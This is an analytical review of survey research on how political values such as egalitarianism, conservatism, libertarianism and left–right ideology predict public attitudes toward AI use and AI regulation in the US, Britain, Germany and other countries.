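The egalitarian result concerns expected benefit and use, so it does not mean that egalitarians want AI to be unregulated. A person can welcome an AI system that detects cancer and also want the law to require proof that it works equally well for black and white patients.

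Individualism predicted more support for using AI and conservatism predicted less, although American conservatives often sound like individualists when they talk about government. Conservatives also expected less benefit from AI. Something in conservatism other than dislike of interference must explain this, perhaps attachment to familiar ways of doing things. Research on conservatives' reluctance to let AI make decisions has explored that possibility. A poll that records only ideology combines the two tendencies and may show one weak relationship instead of two stronger ones.

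Conservatives wanted less AI but were also less supportive of government regulation of it. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs were keener on AI and more likely to want it managed and regulated. Neither pattern fits a single scale of attitudes running from confining AI to freeing it.

Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in autonomous weapons and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen). Older people showed the same pattern. Conservatives who trust the police and the armed forces may see AI as another tool for those institutions, in which case their answers reflect their opinion of the institutions more than their opinion of AI.

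The short descriptions may have strengthened the pattern. The policing description included the objection that such systems "simply increase arrests in minority neighborhoods", which gave liberals and egalitarians a specific reason to object. The weapons description mentioned keeping service members out of danger. Egalitarianism did affect support for these two applications differently from most others, but in a separate, exploratory regression, it still predicted more support for autonomous weapons among the public and less among the students. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suspect that campaigns against such weapons had reached people in computing and almost nobody else.

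### Why would egalitarians favour AI?

The researchers suggest that egalitarians see AI as a check on hierarchy, hoping that a machine will be fairer than a prejudiced official. If so, cultural theory would still hold, and only the assumption that egalitarians view AI as they view nuclear reactors would be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that egalitarians may not expect AI to be fairer than human officials. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that developers increasingly regard bias as a serious problem in automated decisions, and that people think less of these systems once they learn about it. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* used experiments and large collections of text to reach the conclusion in its title. If Americans associate AI with dominant groups, egalitarians have little reason to expect much from it. But an association in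 everyday language doesn't show what egalitarians in particular believe, and neither study asked them whether they thought a machine would be fairer than an official.

The positive egalitarian effect may instead result from the choice of control variables. The techno-skepticism scale includes statements such as "new technologies are more about making profits rather than making peoples' lives better", which capture the distrust of industry that cultural theory expects of egalitarians. By holding techno-skepticism constant, the model compares egalitarians with other people who are equally cynical about technology firms. This removes much of the opposition the theory predicts, so the remaining effect could be positive even if egalitarians as a whole were no keener on AI than anyone else. The researchers accept that egalitarianism may cause techno-skepticism. If it does, removing techno-skepticism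 from the model should shrink the egalitarian effect or even turn it negative.

The wording of the scales may also have affected the results. When every egalitarian statement invites agreement, people who tend to agree with any statement score as egalitarian, and they may also agree that AI will benefit them and that people should use it. They would score as individualist as well. In principle, individualism and egalitarianism are opposed, and students who scored high on one did tend to score low on the other. This tendency was much weaker in the general public, but it came close to the students' level once the researchers excluded respondents who had failed attention checks.

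Leaving those respondents out changed the other results only slightly, which is evidence that carelessness didn't produce the egalitarian finding. Agreeableness could still explain it, since someone who reads every question closely may also prefer to say yes.

Both of these explanations can also account for the strange result that risk-averse people favoured AI, which the researchers' own explanation, a hope that machines will weaken hierarchies, cannot. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take this result as a sign that risk aversion and techno-skepticism measure largely separate things. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why cautious people would be keener on a new technology.

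Egalitarians may also not have heard the case against AI by 2021. The definition they read mentioned diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and identifying people from photographs, but did not mention biased decisions. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, people with opposed worldviews differed little until they read about the technology's risks and benefits. The split between the public and the students over autonomous weapons fits this explanation but only weakly supports it, because people who choose a master's degree in computing differ from the public in many ways besides what they know.

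O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also did not test Kahan's full hypothesis. He expects the sharpest disagreements between people who combine two values, such as hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Their model estimated a separate effect for each value but did not estimate the effect of combining them, so it would not detect a difference if egalitarians who favour strong government held quite different views from egalitarians who want to be left alone.

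### Would the results hold today?

The quotas made the public sample resemble the country in age, gender, ethnicity and region, but people who take surveys online are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't. The researchers classed about a quarter of the public sample as inattentive, compared with 14 per cent of the students. They kept inattentive respondents in the main analysis because attention varies with age and education, so removing them would have made the sample less representative. They expected that keeping them would make the relationships look weaker than they are.

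Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't show whether a change in values leads to a change in attitudes. Something else, such as growing up among engineers, might encourage both self-reliance and a liking for computers.

The survey's date matters most, because most of the public sample answered between 3 and 5 May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few respondents had talked with an AI system that could hold a conversation, and few politicians had taken a position on the subject. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes opinion as still changing and finds Americans more concerned than optimistic, which is gloomier than the 2021 sample.

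The phrase "regulated by the government" may also mean something different to respondents now than it did in 2021. The survey began little more than three months into Joe Biden's presidency, so some conservatives may have resisted regulation because a Democratic administration would have carried it out. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A person can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to try, but the reversal shows that views of "the government" depend partly on who is running it.

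No American study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the test with the individualism and egalitarianism scales, though several come close. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* analysed a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 Americans about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI, restrictions that the 2021 survey left out. It predicted support from ideology, trust in government and companies, and the risk people saw in AI, but did not measure either value. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* cites Douglas and Wildavsky, but groups Americans by their answers about AI rather than about society.

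*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers both values in a study of how people in different countries discussed ChatGPT. Based on the 2021 American result, it predicts that individualism goes with a warmer reception. Even if more individualist countries are more enthusiastic, that would not confirm the American finding, which is about individuals. Individualist countries tend to be rich, which could explain their enthusiasm, and the enthusiasts within them could be the less individualist citizens.

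*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) is the largest recent study of values and AI. It analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey, which asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best overall predictor of a favourable answer, and it was among the leading predictors in every sample. Flanders and Nungsari also grouped respondents into 11 profiles by their values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the profiles, and most disagreement was between people in the same profile.

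Views on redistribution, which are close to egalitarianism, separated AI's admirers from its critics in some profiles but not others. Flanders and Nungsari did not use Kahan's scales or ask about regulation, so their results don't contradict the American ones. But they make it more likely that techno-skepticism, rather than individualism or egalitarianism, accounted for much of the 2021 model's predictive power.

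### American libertarians

Individualism is the closest measure in the 2021 survey to libertarianism in the American sense. If libertarians resemble other individualists, they should be more favourable than most people to using AI and should dislike a government regulator. But a churchgoing conservative who wants lower taxes and longer prison sentences can score as high on individualism as a libertarian who wants to legalise drugs. The two might well disagree about predictive policing, because conservatives were unusually favourable to this use of AI, while a libertarian would have reason to fear the new powers it gives the state.

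Published polls provide little evidence about libertarians' attitudes toward AI because they seldom report libertarians as a separate group. The AI Policy Institute's poll AIPI (2026) asked how people had voted in 2020 and listed the Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, among the answers, but it reported results only for Democrats, Republicans and independents. It counted the 5 per cent of respondents who said they belonged to "something else" as independents, which would group Libertarian Party members with Greens.

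A separate column for Jorgensen voters would not have helped much. She won about 1 per cent of the national vote, so a poll of 1,000 people would include roughly a dozen of her voters, and their answers would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. Many people who call themselves libertarian also vote Republican. To learn what libertarians think, a pollster would have to ask a large sample whether the label fits them, or combine a question on economic freedom with one on personal freedom. British results for "libertarians" are no substitute, because the word has a different meaning in Britain.

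### People who prefer hierarchy

Psychologists measure attitudes to equality between groups with social dominance orientation, which Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues defined as the extent to which a person wants their own group to dominate and be superior to others. High scorers prefer a society where some groups rank above others, so the measure is close to the reverse of Kahan's egalitarianism. If egalitarians like AI because it threatens hierarchies, people high in social dominance orientation should dislike it for the same reason.

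The American evidence is about a different question, whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of 283. They expected that people who rank some human groups above others would also rank humans above machines, because earlier research had found that such people tend to put humans far above animals.

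The data did not support this. Social dominance orientation was not significantly related to how much mind people expected future AI to have, how wide a circle of beings they cared about, or whether they thought fairness applied to AI (standardised coefficient 0.02). People who preferred hierarchy were slightly more inclined to discount a being because it was made of silicon, but the correlation was only 0.16.

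This is a weak test because the sample leaned liberal and averaged only 2.26 on a 1 to 7 scale of social dominance orientation, so it included few people who strongly favored hierarchy. A sample with more conservatives might give a different result. The model also controlled for political views before adding social dominance orientation, which left less for social dominance orientation to explain because the two overlap. Pauketat and Anthis suggest instead that prejudice against machines may be psychologically separate from the wish to rank human groups.

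In the newest study, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) surveyed 472 people in Serbia about ChatGPT. Men high in social dominance orientation had more negative attitudes toward the chatbot, as the hierarchy explanation predicts, but women high in it had more positive ones. That explanation doesn't account for the difference between men and women. Egalitarians and their opponents also may not have a chatbot that helps with homework in mind when they think about AI and social rank.

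## What do left–right and libertarian–authoritarian values predict in other countries?

In Britain, political values moderately predict what people think of police facial recognition but only weakly predict whether they want laws on AI. Libertarians there are slightly more likely than authoritarians to want such laws, a surprising result that the way researchers classify people as libertarian helps explain. In a larger study of seven countries, the effect of left–right views on support for regulation was too small to distinguish from zero.

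### Eight uses of AI in Britain

The British evidence comes from the NatCen Opinion Panel, whose members have all answered the questions behind both British scales. NatCen recruits them through the British Social Attitudes survey, for which it wrote to a random sample of addresses in 2024 (NatCen, *Technical details*, 2025). Many of the American polls rely on volunteers instead.

Sippy and colleagues used a survey that asked panel members how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses of AI, both on four-step scales. The researchers subtracted concern from benefit to get a score from −3 to +3, where a positive score means that benefit outweighs concern. They then compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. Leaving out the middle third makes the gaps look wider than they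 would be between two typical people.

The table gives the average scores, starting with the use that most divides libertarians from authoritarians.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
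| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Large language models (such as ChatGPT) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Detecting the risk of cancer from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On balance, the left, the right, libertarians and authoritarians all favor police use of facial recognition, but authoritarians favor it more than twice as strongly as libertarians do. Libertarians and the left think the concerns about using AI in welfare decisions outweigh the benefits, while authoritarians and the right think the opposite. Almost everyone welcomes AI for cancer detection. Authoritarians are the most hostile to driverless cars, which reverses the usual order.

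The British right is at least as favourable as the left to every use on the list, whereas American conservatives were warier of AI than liberals in the 2021 survey. The British left–right scale covers only economic questions, so people on its right may have more in common with American individualists, who also liked AI, than with American conservatives.

A net score of zero can mean that someone has strong hopes and equally strong fears, or that they feel little either way. The separate answers show that the left and right mostly agree about the benefits but disagree about the dangers. For mental health chatbots, 36 per cent of people on the left and 35 per cent on the right saw benefits, but 68 per cent on the left were concerned, compared with 59 per cent on the right.

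Respondents also chose specific worries from a list. On facial recognition, 63 per cent of the left and 45 per cent of the right worried about false accusations. On welfare decisions, 23 per cent of the left and 8 per cent of the right worried about discrimination. The left was also more worried about job losses in every case where the list included them. Cultural theory predicts that people who care about economic equality will react in this sort of way, although American egalitarians did not in 2021.

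Libertarians shared the left's worry about discrimination but not its worry about jobs. A quarter of libertarians thought that facial recognition might discriminate against some groups, compared with 9 per cent of authoritarians. Libertarians were also more likely than authoritarians to expect AI to make things faster in seven of the eight cases. The report's summary of key findings mistakenly lists authoritarians as the group that saw more benefit from speed.

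Sippy and colleagues used a regression to control for age, education, income, digital skills and ethnicity, which could account for some of these differences. The effect of the libertarian–authoritarian scale remained large for facial recognition, where each point toward the authoritarian end added 0.52 to the net score. But the whole model explained only 16 per cent of the variation for facial recognition, and between 1 and 9 per cent for the other seven uses.

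The regression also casts doubt on one explanation for the result on driverless cars. Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians are keener on consumer products because these widen people's choices. But with the controls in place, libertarians and authoritarians no longer differed over robotic care assistants, and authoritarians were more favourable towards large language models and mental health chatbots, although using a chatbot is at least as much a personal choice as using a car. Authoritarians may instead dislike the prospect of disorder on the roads, which Sippy and colleagues also mention.

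### Who counts as a libertarian in Britain?

A British "libertarian" is someone Americans would probably call a social liberal or a civil libertarian, because the scale's six statements, listed in What Scotland Thinks' *About these data*, concern order and tradition rather than the economy. Sippy and colleagues write that libertarians prefer "minimal state intervention", but the six statements only partly support this. Someone who rejects all six distrusts the state's power to punish and censor, which is a reason to want limits on how the police use cameras but not to oppose inspections of technology companies.

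The survey asked people which of eight options would make them more comfortable with AI, and let them choose as many as they liked. Seventy-two per cent chose laws and regulations, up from 62 per cent in the previous round in November 2022. Libertarians chose them more often than authoritarians (77 per cent against 67 per cent), and the left more often than the right (76 per cent against 70 per cent). Fewer people in each group chose approval by a government regulator: 58 per cent of libertarians and of the left, 55 per cent of the right and 54 per cent of authoritarians.

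After Sippy and colleagues controlled for age, education and the other background traits, libertarians were still more likely to choose laws but no longer more likely to choose a regulator's approval. The option about laws mentioned prohibiting certain uses of AI, and a prohibition can restrict the police and the benefits office as well as companies. A regulator's approval reassures only people who trust the official who gives it. The two results suggest that libertarians in the British sense have a reason to want restraints on authority but no special reason to trust a regulator.

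Some of the ten-point gap may reflect authoritarians' lower concern about AI rather than their opinion of laws. Authoritarians are less worried about several of these uses, and people who aren't worried about AI don't need a law to make them comfortable with it. Sippy and colleagues did not control for concern when they analysed the answers on regulation.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, is a less likely explanation. Agreement with any of the six statements counts as authoritarian, so if habitual agreers also tick more boxes than other people, authoritarians would look more favourable to regulation than they are. This would shrink the libertarians' lead.

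None of this reveals much about free-market libertarians, who would be on the right of the economic scale and at the libertarian end of the other. The regression for laws allows a rough guess. It expresses its results in log-odds, a unit that statisticians use for yes-or-no answers because they can add it up without ever predicting a probability above 100 per cent. Each point to the right changes the log-odds of choosing laws by −0.12, and each point toward the libertarian end changes them by +0.21. For someone one point further right and one point more libertarian than average, the sum is:

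−0.12 + 0.21 = +0.09

At the overall level of 72 per cent, this is a difference of about two percentage points. The same sum for a regulator's approval comes to −0.11, or about three points in the other direction. So a free-market libertarian should hold roughly average views on both. But this is right only if the effects of the two values add together, and Sippy and colleagues did not test whether people who combine them think differently from everyone else. For example, someone who objects to the state on principle might well reject every option that involves it.

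Income and basic digital skills were stronger predictors of choosing laws than either scale. A household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, raised the log-odds of choosing laws by 0.52, as much as a move of two and a half points along the five-point libertarian–authoritarian scale. Basic digital skills had about the same effect.

### Seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg tested in seven countries whether left–right views predict attitudes toward regulating AI. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7.

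A proposal to protect people's safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than an otherwise similar one to promote innovation. Putting governments in charge instead of technology firms raised a proposal's chance of winning by about three points, as did making the rules international instead of national.

These averages hide large differences between countries. The preference for safety was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only three in India and one in China, where it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Chinese respondents favoured government rules by ten points, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

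Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by asking whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments or individuals should make sure that people have enough to live on. They averaged the answers and classed people as left, centre or right. Before the experiment, respondents also rated how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28.

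People on the left scored 0.09 higher on this question than those in the centre, and people on the right scored 0.04 lower, with other characteristics held constant. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and people over 65 scored 0.60 higher than those under 35.

A second version of the analysis used only whether people scored at least 5. Its results table marks the figure for the left as significant at the 5 per cent level, but that figure is only about 1.8 times its standard error, and it would need to be nearly 2 times. The study's conclusion about ideology stands, though the left may be slightly more favourable to regulation than the centre.

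The model also controlled for how risky people thought AI was and how much they trusted governments and technology firms. These controls probably didn't hide a real effect of ideology, because the correlation between ideology and support for regulation was only 0.02 before any controls. They could have hidden one if being on the left made people distrust firms and that distrust made them want regulation.

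Ideology was not much better at predicting which proposals people chose, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected the left to prefer government rules more strongly. Social position mattered more. People with high incomes, a university education and a professional or managerial job put nine percentage points less weight on safety, and nine points more on having governments in charge, than people with none of these advantages.

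People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, had a stronger preference for safety. Respondents who agreed that their country should work with others on global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, favoured international rules on AI, while those who disagreed had essentially no such preference.

Politics is still related to these views. Willingness to give up sovereignty, which is also a political value, had a correlation of 0.23 with support for regulation, more than ten times that of left–right ideology. Some of this correlation may reflect a general tendency to agree with statements, because the two questions were consecutive and used the same agreement scale.

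### Does "requires regulation" hide a difference?

Almost anyone can agree that AI requires regulation, because the statement doesn't specify who would regulate what, or with what downsides. Later in the same survey, Lundgren and Tallberg described self-regulation by technology firms as one way to regulate AI. A socialist who wants a state licensing agency and a business owner who trusts an industry code could both have answered 6 out of 7, even though they disagree about the state's role in business, which usually divides left from right.

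The experiment partly answers this objection, because its questions were directly about governments and firms, and there was still little difference between left and right. But every choice was between two proposals for regulation, so people who wanted no rules still had to pick one. They could show their opposition only in the ratings, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4.

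In late 2018 and the first half of 2019, almost 48,000 adults in New Zealand's long-running national survey of attitudes and values said whether they supported "Strict regulation limiting the development and use of Artificial Intelligence". The wording might matter because it combines regulation with restriction. People in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to support the statement, and education made no significant difference.

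Income and education had different effects elsewhere. In the seven-country survey, better-educated and richer people agreed more that AI requires regulation, and in Britain people with higher incomes were more likely to find laws reassuring. Perhaps well-off people are more likely to support regulation in general, while poorer people are more likely to support strict limits. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since New Zealanders answered before ChatGPT existed. If strict limits and general regulation appeal to different people, questions about them could also divide left and right differently.

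The New Zealand results can't settle that, because the analysis of the AI question included neither party nor ideology. It covered six personality traits and about a dozen background characteristics, which together explained just over 5 per cent of the variation in support for strict limits on AI. Other factors, which could include politics, explain most of the variation.

### Voters and AI users in Germany

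A German survey found a political difference even with a question nearly as general as "requires regulation". In June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, telephone interviewers asked 1,506 people in Germany whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Nine in ten said yes. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli estimated support at 94 per cent among people who intended to vote for a left-wing party and 88 per cent among those who intended to vote for a right-wing one. Support was lowest, at 84 per cent, in a mixed group that included non-voters. Losing interest in party politics may reduce support for AI rules more than being on the right does.

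The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join answers that help predict one another. An arrow runs from vote intention to support for legal requirements, so knowing how someone intends to vote helps predict their support, even after accounting for the other answers that point directly to it. Software found most of the arrows in the data, but the researchers barred any from opinions about AI to politics, so the diagram can't show whether views on AI affect how people vote.

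Cremaschi and colleagues attribute 13.4 per cent of the variance in support to vote intention, which would make it far more important in Germany than ideology is elsewhere. This figure is misleading. Overall support is 90 per cent and ranges only from 84 to 94 per cent across the three groups, so differences between the groups can account for at most 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers, whatever the size of each group. The 13.4 per cent seems to be a share of the much smaller variation in the model's predicted probabilities.

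In the same calculation, people's judgement of EU regulation was more than twice as important as vote intention, yet only 23 per cent of respondents had heard of that regulation. The rest were probably expressing a general feeling about whether anyone had AI under control, which fits the researchers' finding that judgements of the regulation depended mostly on fear of AI becoming uncontrollable.

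Cremaschi and colleagues compared people who saw AI as a risk with people who saw it as an opportunity, counting those who answered "both" in each group. Vote intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements in the first group but not in the second. Left and right may have little to disagree about until people think AI is dangerous and have to decide whether the state should step in. If so, political differences could widen as more people come to see AI as a threat. But the contrast is suggestive at best, because the groups overlap and the missing link means only that the analysis found too little evidence of one.

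*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) compares what Germans and Americans want from AI products. In March 2024, 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans were asked how important four things were when they chose an AI service: accuracy, safeguards against dangerous or illegal content, efforts to reduce bias, and an "aspirational" picture of society that encourages good values. Someone can want all of these from a product without wanting the law to require any of them.

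Across Germany and the United States, people further to the left cared slightly more about accuracy, safety and reducing bias. The difference was largest for reducing bias, whose importance fell by 0.16 points in Germany and 0.11 in the United States with each step to the right on a seven-point scale. Germans cluster nearer the middle of that scale than Americans do, so the two effects are almost equal in standard deviations, at about 0.11 in Germany and 0.13 in the United States. On this question at least, ideology divides Germans about as much as Americans, and only slightly in both countries.

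In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's separate results for each country, Germans on the left were more favorable toward the aspirational picture than Germans on the right, while ideology made no significant difference among Americans. These results contradict their written claim that ideology matters for this picture in the United States.

Germans who believed more strongly that anyone should be able to express any idea, however controversial, thought AI safeguards and bias reduction more important, even though these can limit what a system produces. Among Americans, free speech views made no significant difference to either. In Germany, as in Britain, a belief in personal freedom therefore went with wanting more control over AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a machine's output as speech that deserves protection. It is also possible that some Germans gave high marks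 to everything.

### Small effects in Britain, none across seven countries

The British and seven-country results on regulation are more alike than the labels "small" and "none" suggest. In the seven-country model, the left scores 0.13 points higher than the right, or about 0.08 of a standard deviation. The six-point British gap over laws is about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and it compares only the leftmost and rightmost thirds. Lundgren and Tallberg also tested the left and the right separately against the centre, which is more likely to miss a small left–right difference than comparing the two directly. Their data are plausibly consistent with an effect as large as the British one.

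Lundgren and Tallberg also had no equivalent of the libertarian–authoritarian scale. In the British regression, that scale has nearly twice the effect of the left–right scale on the choice of laws, and it also has a much larger effect on opinion of police facial recognition. Questions only about incomes, ownership and welfare would miss most of this. The biggest British differences also concern whether a use of AI is a good thing, but Lundgren and Tallberg asked only how to regulate AI in policing, not whether the police should have it.

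Combining the countries may also have hidden differences between them. The model lets average support vary by country but uses a single effect of being on the left for all of them. If the left wants more regulation in the United States but less in another country, the two effects will partly cancel out. Left and right may not mean the same thing in every country either. A Chinese respondent who favours public ownership may be endorsing the existing system, while an American who favours it wants to change theirs.

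Careless answers and uneven samples would have made any remaining effect of ideology harder to detect. Nearly four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check. In the United Kingdom, only 3 per cent of the sample had a low level of education, so the researchers had to give some people 16 times the average weight. The preferences in the experiment hardly changed when the researchers dropped inattentive respondents or removed the weights, but those preferences were much stronger than any effect of ideology is likely to be.

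The missing libertarian–authoritarian scale and the combining of countries probably matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg could check the effect of combining countries by estimating the effect of ideology separately for the 2,029 people they surveyed in the United Kingdom. To learn whether the libertarian–authoritarian scale matters in Brazil or India, they would need to find statements about order and tradition that mean the same thing in each country, then run a new survey.

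## Are conservatives more reluctant to let AI make decisions?

In studies published in 2021, American conservatives were slightly less willing than liberals to rely on AI for medical diagnosis and driving. Most later researchers have found no general conservative aversion to AI. Conservatives in their studies were more accepting than liberals of some uses and less accepting of others.

### Comfort with AI doctors and driverless cars

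In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) expected conservatives to trust AI less than liberals do because psychological research suggested that conservatives react more strongly to threat and uncertainty.

In Study 1, 400 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read a description of what AI could do. It also included warnings that AI might take people's jobs, and might one day outgrow human control and hurt people. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so, for medical diagnosis and treatment, for driverless cars and in general. They also rated their own conservatism.

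The table shows the results for social conservatism. The two columns of standardised coefficients control for age, gender, income and education, while the last column gives the R² for conservatism alone.

| Use of AI | Effect on comfort | Effect on perceived risk | Variation in comfort explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1% |
| Driverless cars | −0.19 | 0.22 | 4% |
| AI in general | −0.15 | 0.08 (not significant) | 2% |

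More conservative people were less comfortable in all three cases, but only slightly. Women were about ten points less comfortable than men. Conservatism, gender and the other background traits together explained only 5 to 9 per cent of the variation in comfort.

Castelo and Ward did not ask how comfortable people were with a human doctor or driver. Someone who distrusts doctors may also distrust a machine that does a doctor's job, so some of the discomfort with AI diagnosis may have little to do with AI.

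### From conservatism to risk to aversion

Castelo and Ward propose that conservatives see more risk in AI, and that this makes them less willing to rely on it. They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates indirect effects like those in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model. For driverless cars, people one standard deviation more conservative saw 0.21 standard deviations more risk. Each standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.76 less comfort. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect through risk:

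0.21 × −0.76 = −0.16

The total effect of conservatism in this model was −0.20, so perceived risk could account for about four-fifths of it. Perceived risk could account for about two-thirds of the effect for medical diagnosis, but at most a quarter for AI in general, and that part was not statistically significant. Conservatives must have had some other reason for being less comfortable with AI in general.

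The multiplication doesn't show whether the sense of risk or the discomfort came first. Participants reported their politics, their sense of risk and their comfort in one sitting. A man who dislikes driverless cars because he enjoys driving may call them risky to justify his dislike, and his answers would fit the model just as well. The questions about risk and comfort are also so similar that they may measure almost the same opinion. Castelo and Ward accept that their data fit several models.

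They also argue that conservatism matters only for consequential tasks, where failure has serious effects. In Study 2, 221 people rated 27 tasks from −50 (very inconsequential) to 50 (very consequential). Diagnosing disease scored highest (39) and evaluating jokes lowest (−24). Another 417 people then said how much they would trust AI with each task. More conservative people had less trust in AI for tasks that scored above zero (−0.04), but not for the others (−0.01).

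An effect of −0.04 is tiny and may not be statistically significant. Castelo and Ward analysed more than 11,000 ratings, but these came from only 417 people, and someone who trusts AI to drive a truck will probably trust it to drive a car. They say they adjusted for differences between participants, but a full adjustment would have made it impossible to estimate any overall effect of conservatism, because each person's conservatism was the same for every task. Their adjustment was therefore probably too weak, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

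Study 3 is a better test because Castelo and Ward randomly assigned people to consider either an AI system that recommends music or one that drives a car. They analysed answers from 502 people. More conservative people saw more risk in the car (0.27) but not in the music (0.04). The average risk rating was 64 out of 100 for the car and only 21 for the music, so people had less risk to disagree about with the music.

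Cars and playlists also differ in many ways other than the stakes. British authoritarians, who resemble American social conservatives in some ways, were also hostile to driverless cars, but they strongly favoured police facial recognition, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom. Social conservatives may therefore dislike something specific to driverless cars rather than high-stakes AI in general.

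### Conservative arguments for medical AI

In Studies 4 and 5, Castelo and Ward tried to make conservatives more favourable to AI through moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to values the audience already holds. Earlier researchers had used it to increase conservative support for universal health insurance by arguing that insurance would reduce the number of infected people.

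In Study 4, 400 Americans each read one of two arguments for using AI in healthcare. One was that AI would mean fewer diseased and infected people, which appeals to purity, a value that conservatives tend to stress. The other was that AI would make access to good care more equal, which appeals to fairness. Conservatives' average support was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument. That difference could easily be due to chance, especially as the comparison included only 54 conservatives. Liberals' average support was 7.07 after the purity argument and 7.90 after the fairness argument.

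The purity argument therefore narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals found it less persuasive. The narrowing was statistically significant for only one of the three measures of conservatism, and barely so (p = 0.043).

In Study 5, Castelo and Ward tested a stronger version on 200 conservatives and kept 188 in the analysis. The new text added tradition and patriotism to purity, presenting technological innovation as the American way. Average support was 6.23 among those who read this text and 6.26 among those who read about fairness and care.

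Moral reframing did not make the arguments more persuasive to conservatives, who responded no better to the conservative versions than to the liberal ones. Neither study had a control group that read no argument, so both versions may have persuaded people equally or persuaded nobody.

Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative might have made the case more effectively than university researchers did. They also suggest that the conservatives in these studies may have distrusted Google and Facebook rather than AI itself, which could undermine their main conclusion. Many people associated AI with these companies, which critics often accuse of hostility to conservative views.

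### Later tests of the aversion

Chen and Cui (2025) tested the medical claim directly in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*. Before collecting data, they publicly recorded their prediction that Republicans would be more averse to AI in diagnosis. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M". They randomly assigned people to read that the doctor used AI such as ChatGPT extensively, moderately or not at all, or to read nothing about AI.

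People were much less willing to see a doctor who used AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans' average willingness fell from 0.56 without AI to 0.32 with it, compared with a fall from about 0.57 to 0.32 for the whole sample. Chen and Cui measured party in three ways, and each time the estimated difference between Republicans' reaction to AI and everyone else's was close to zero.

Chen and Cui compared doctors who used AI with doctors who didn't, which let them separate distrust of AI from distrust of doctors. Castelo and Ward could not do this. But Chen and Cui measured party, not social conservatism, and a human doctor remained in charge in every version. A partisan difference may also have existed in 2021 and disappeared by 2024, since Republicans have recently become more favorable toward AI.

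Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that advise employers on whom to interview or courts on whom to release on bail. Liberals and conservatives viewed the algorithm much the same way when it treated everyone equally, or when participants learned nothing about whom it favoured. From Castelo and Ward's work, we would expect conservatives to be warier of AI in both areas, because their raters also thought these decisions had serious consequences, giving hiring and firing a score of 28 and predicting whether an offender will reoffend a score of 23.

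In Lima and colleagues' study, only about 150 people judged each type of algorithm in each setting. A relationship as weak as the one Castelo and Ward found for medical diagnosis would usually go undetected in a group that small. The results are therefore evidence against a strong conservative aversion to algorithms, but they can't rule out a slight one.

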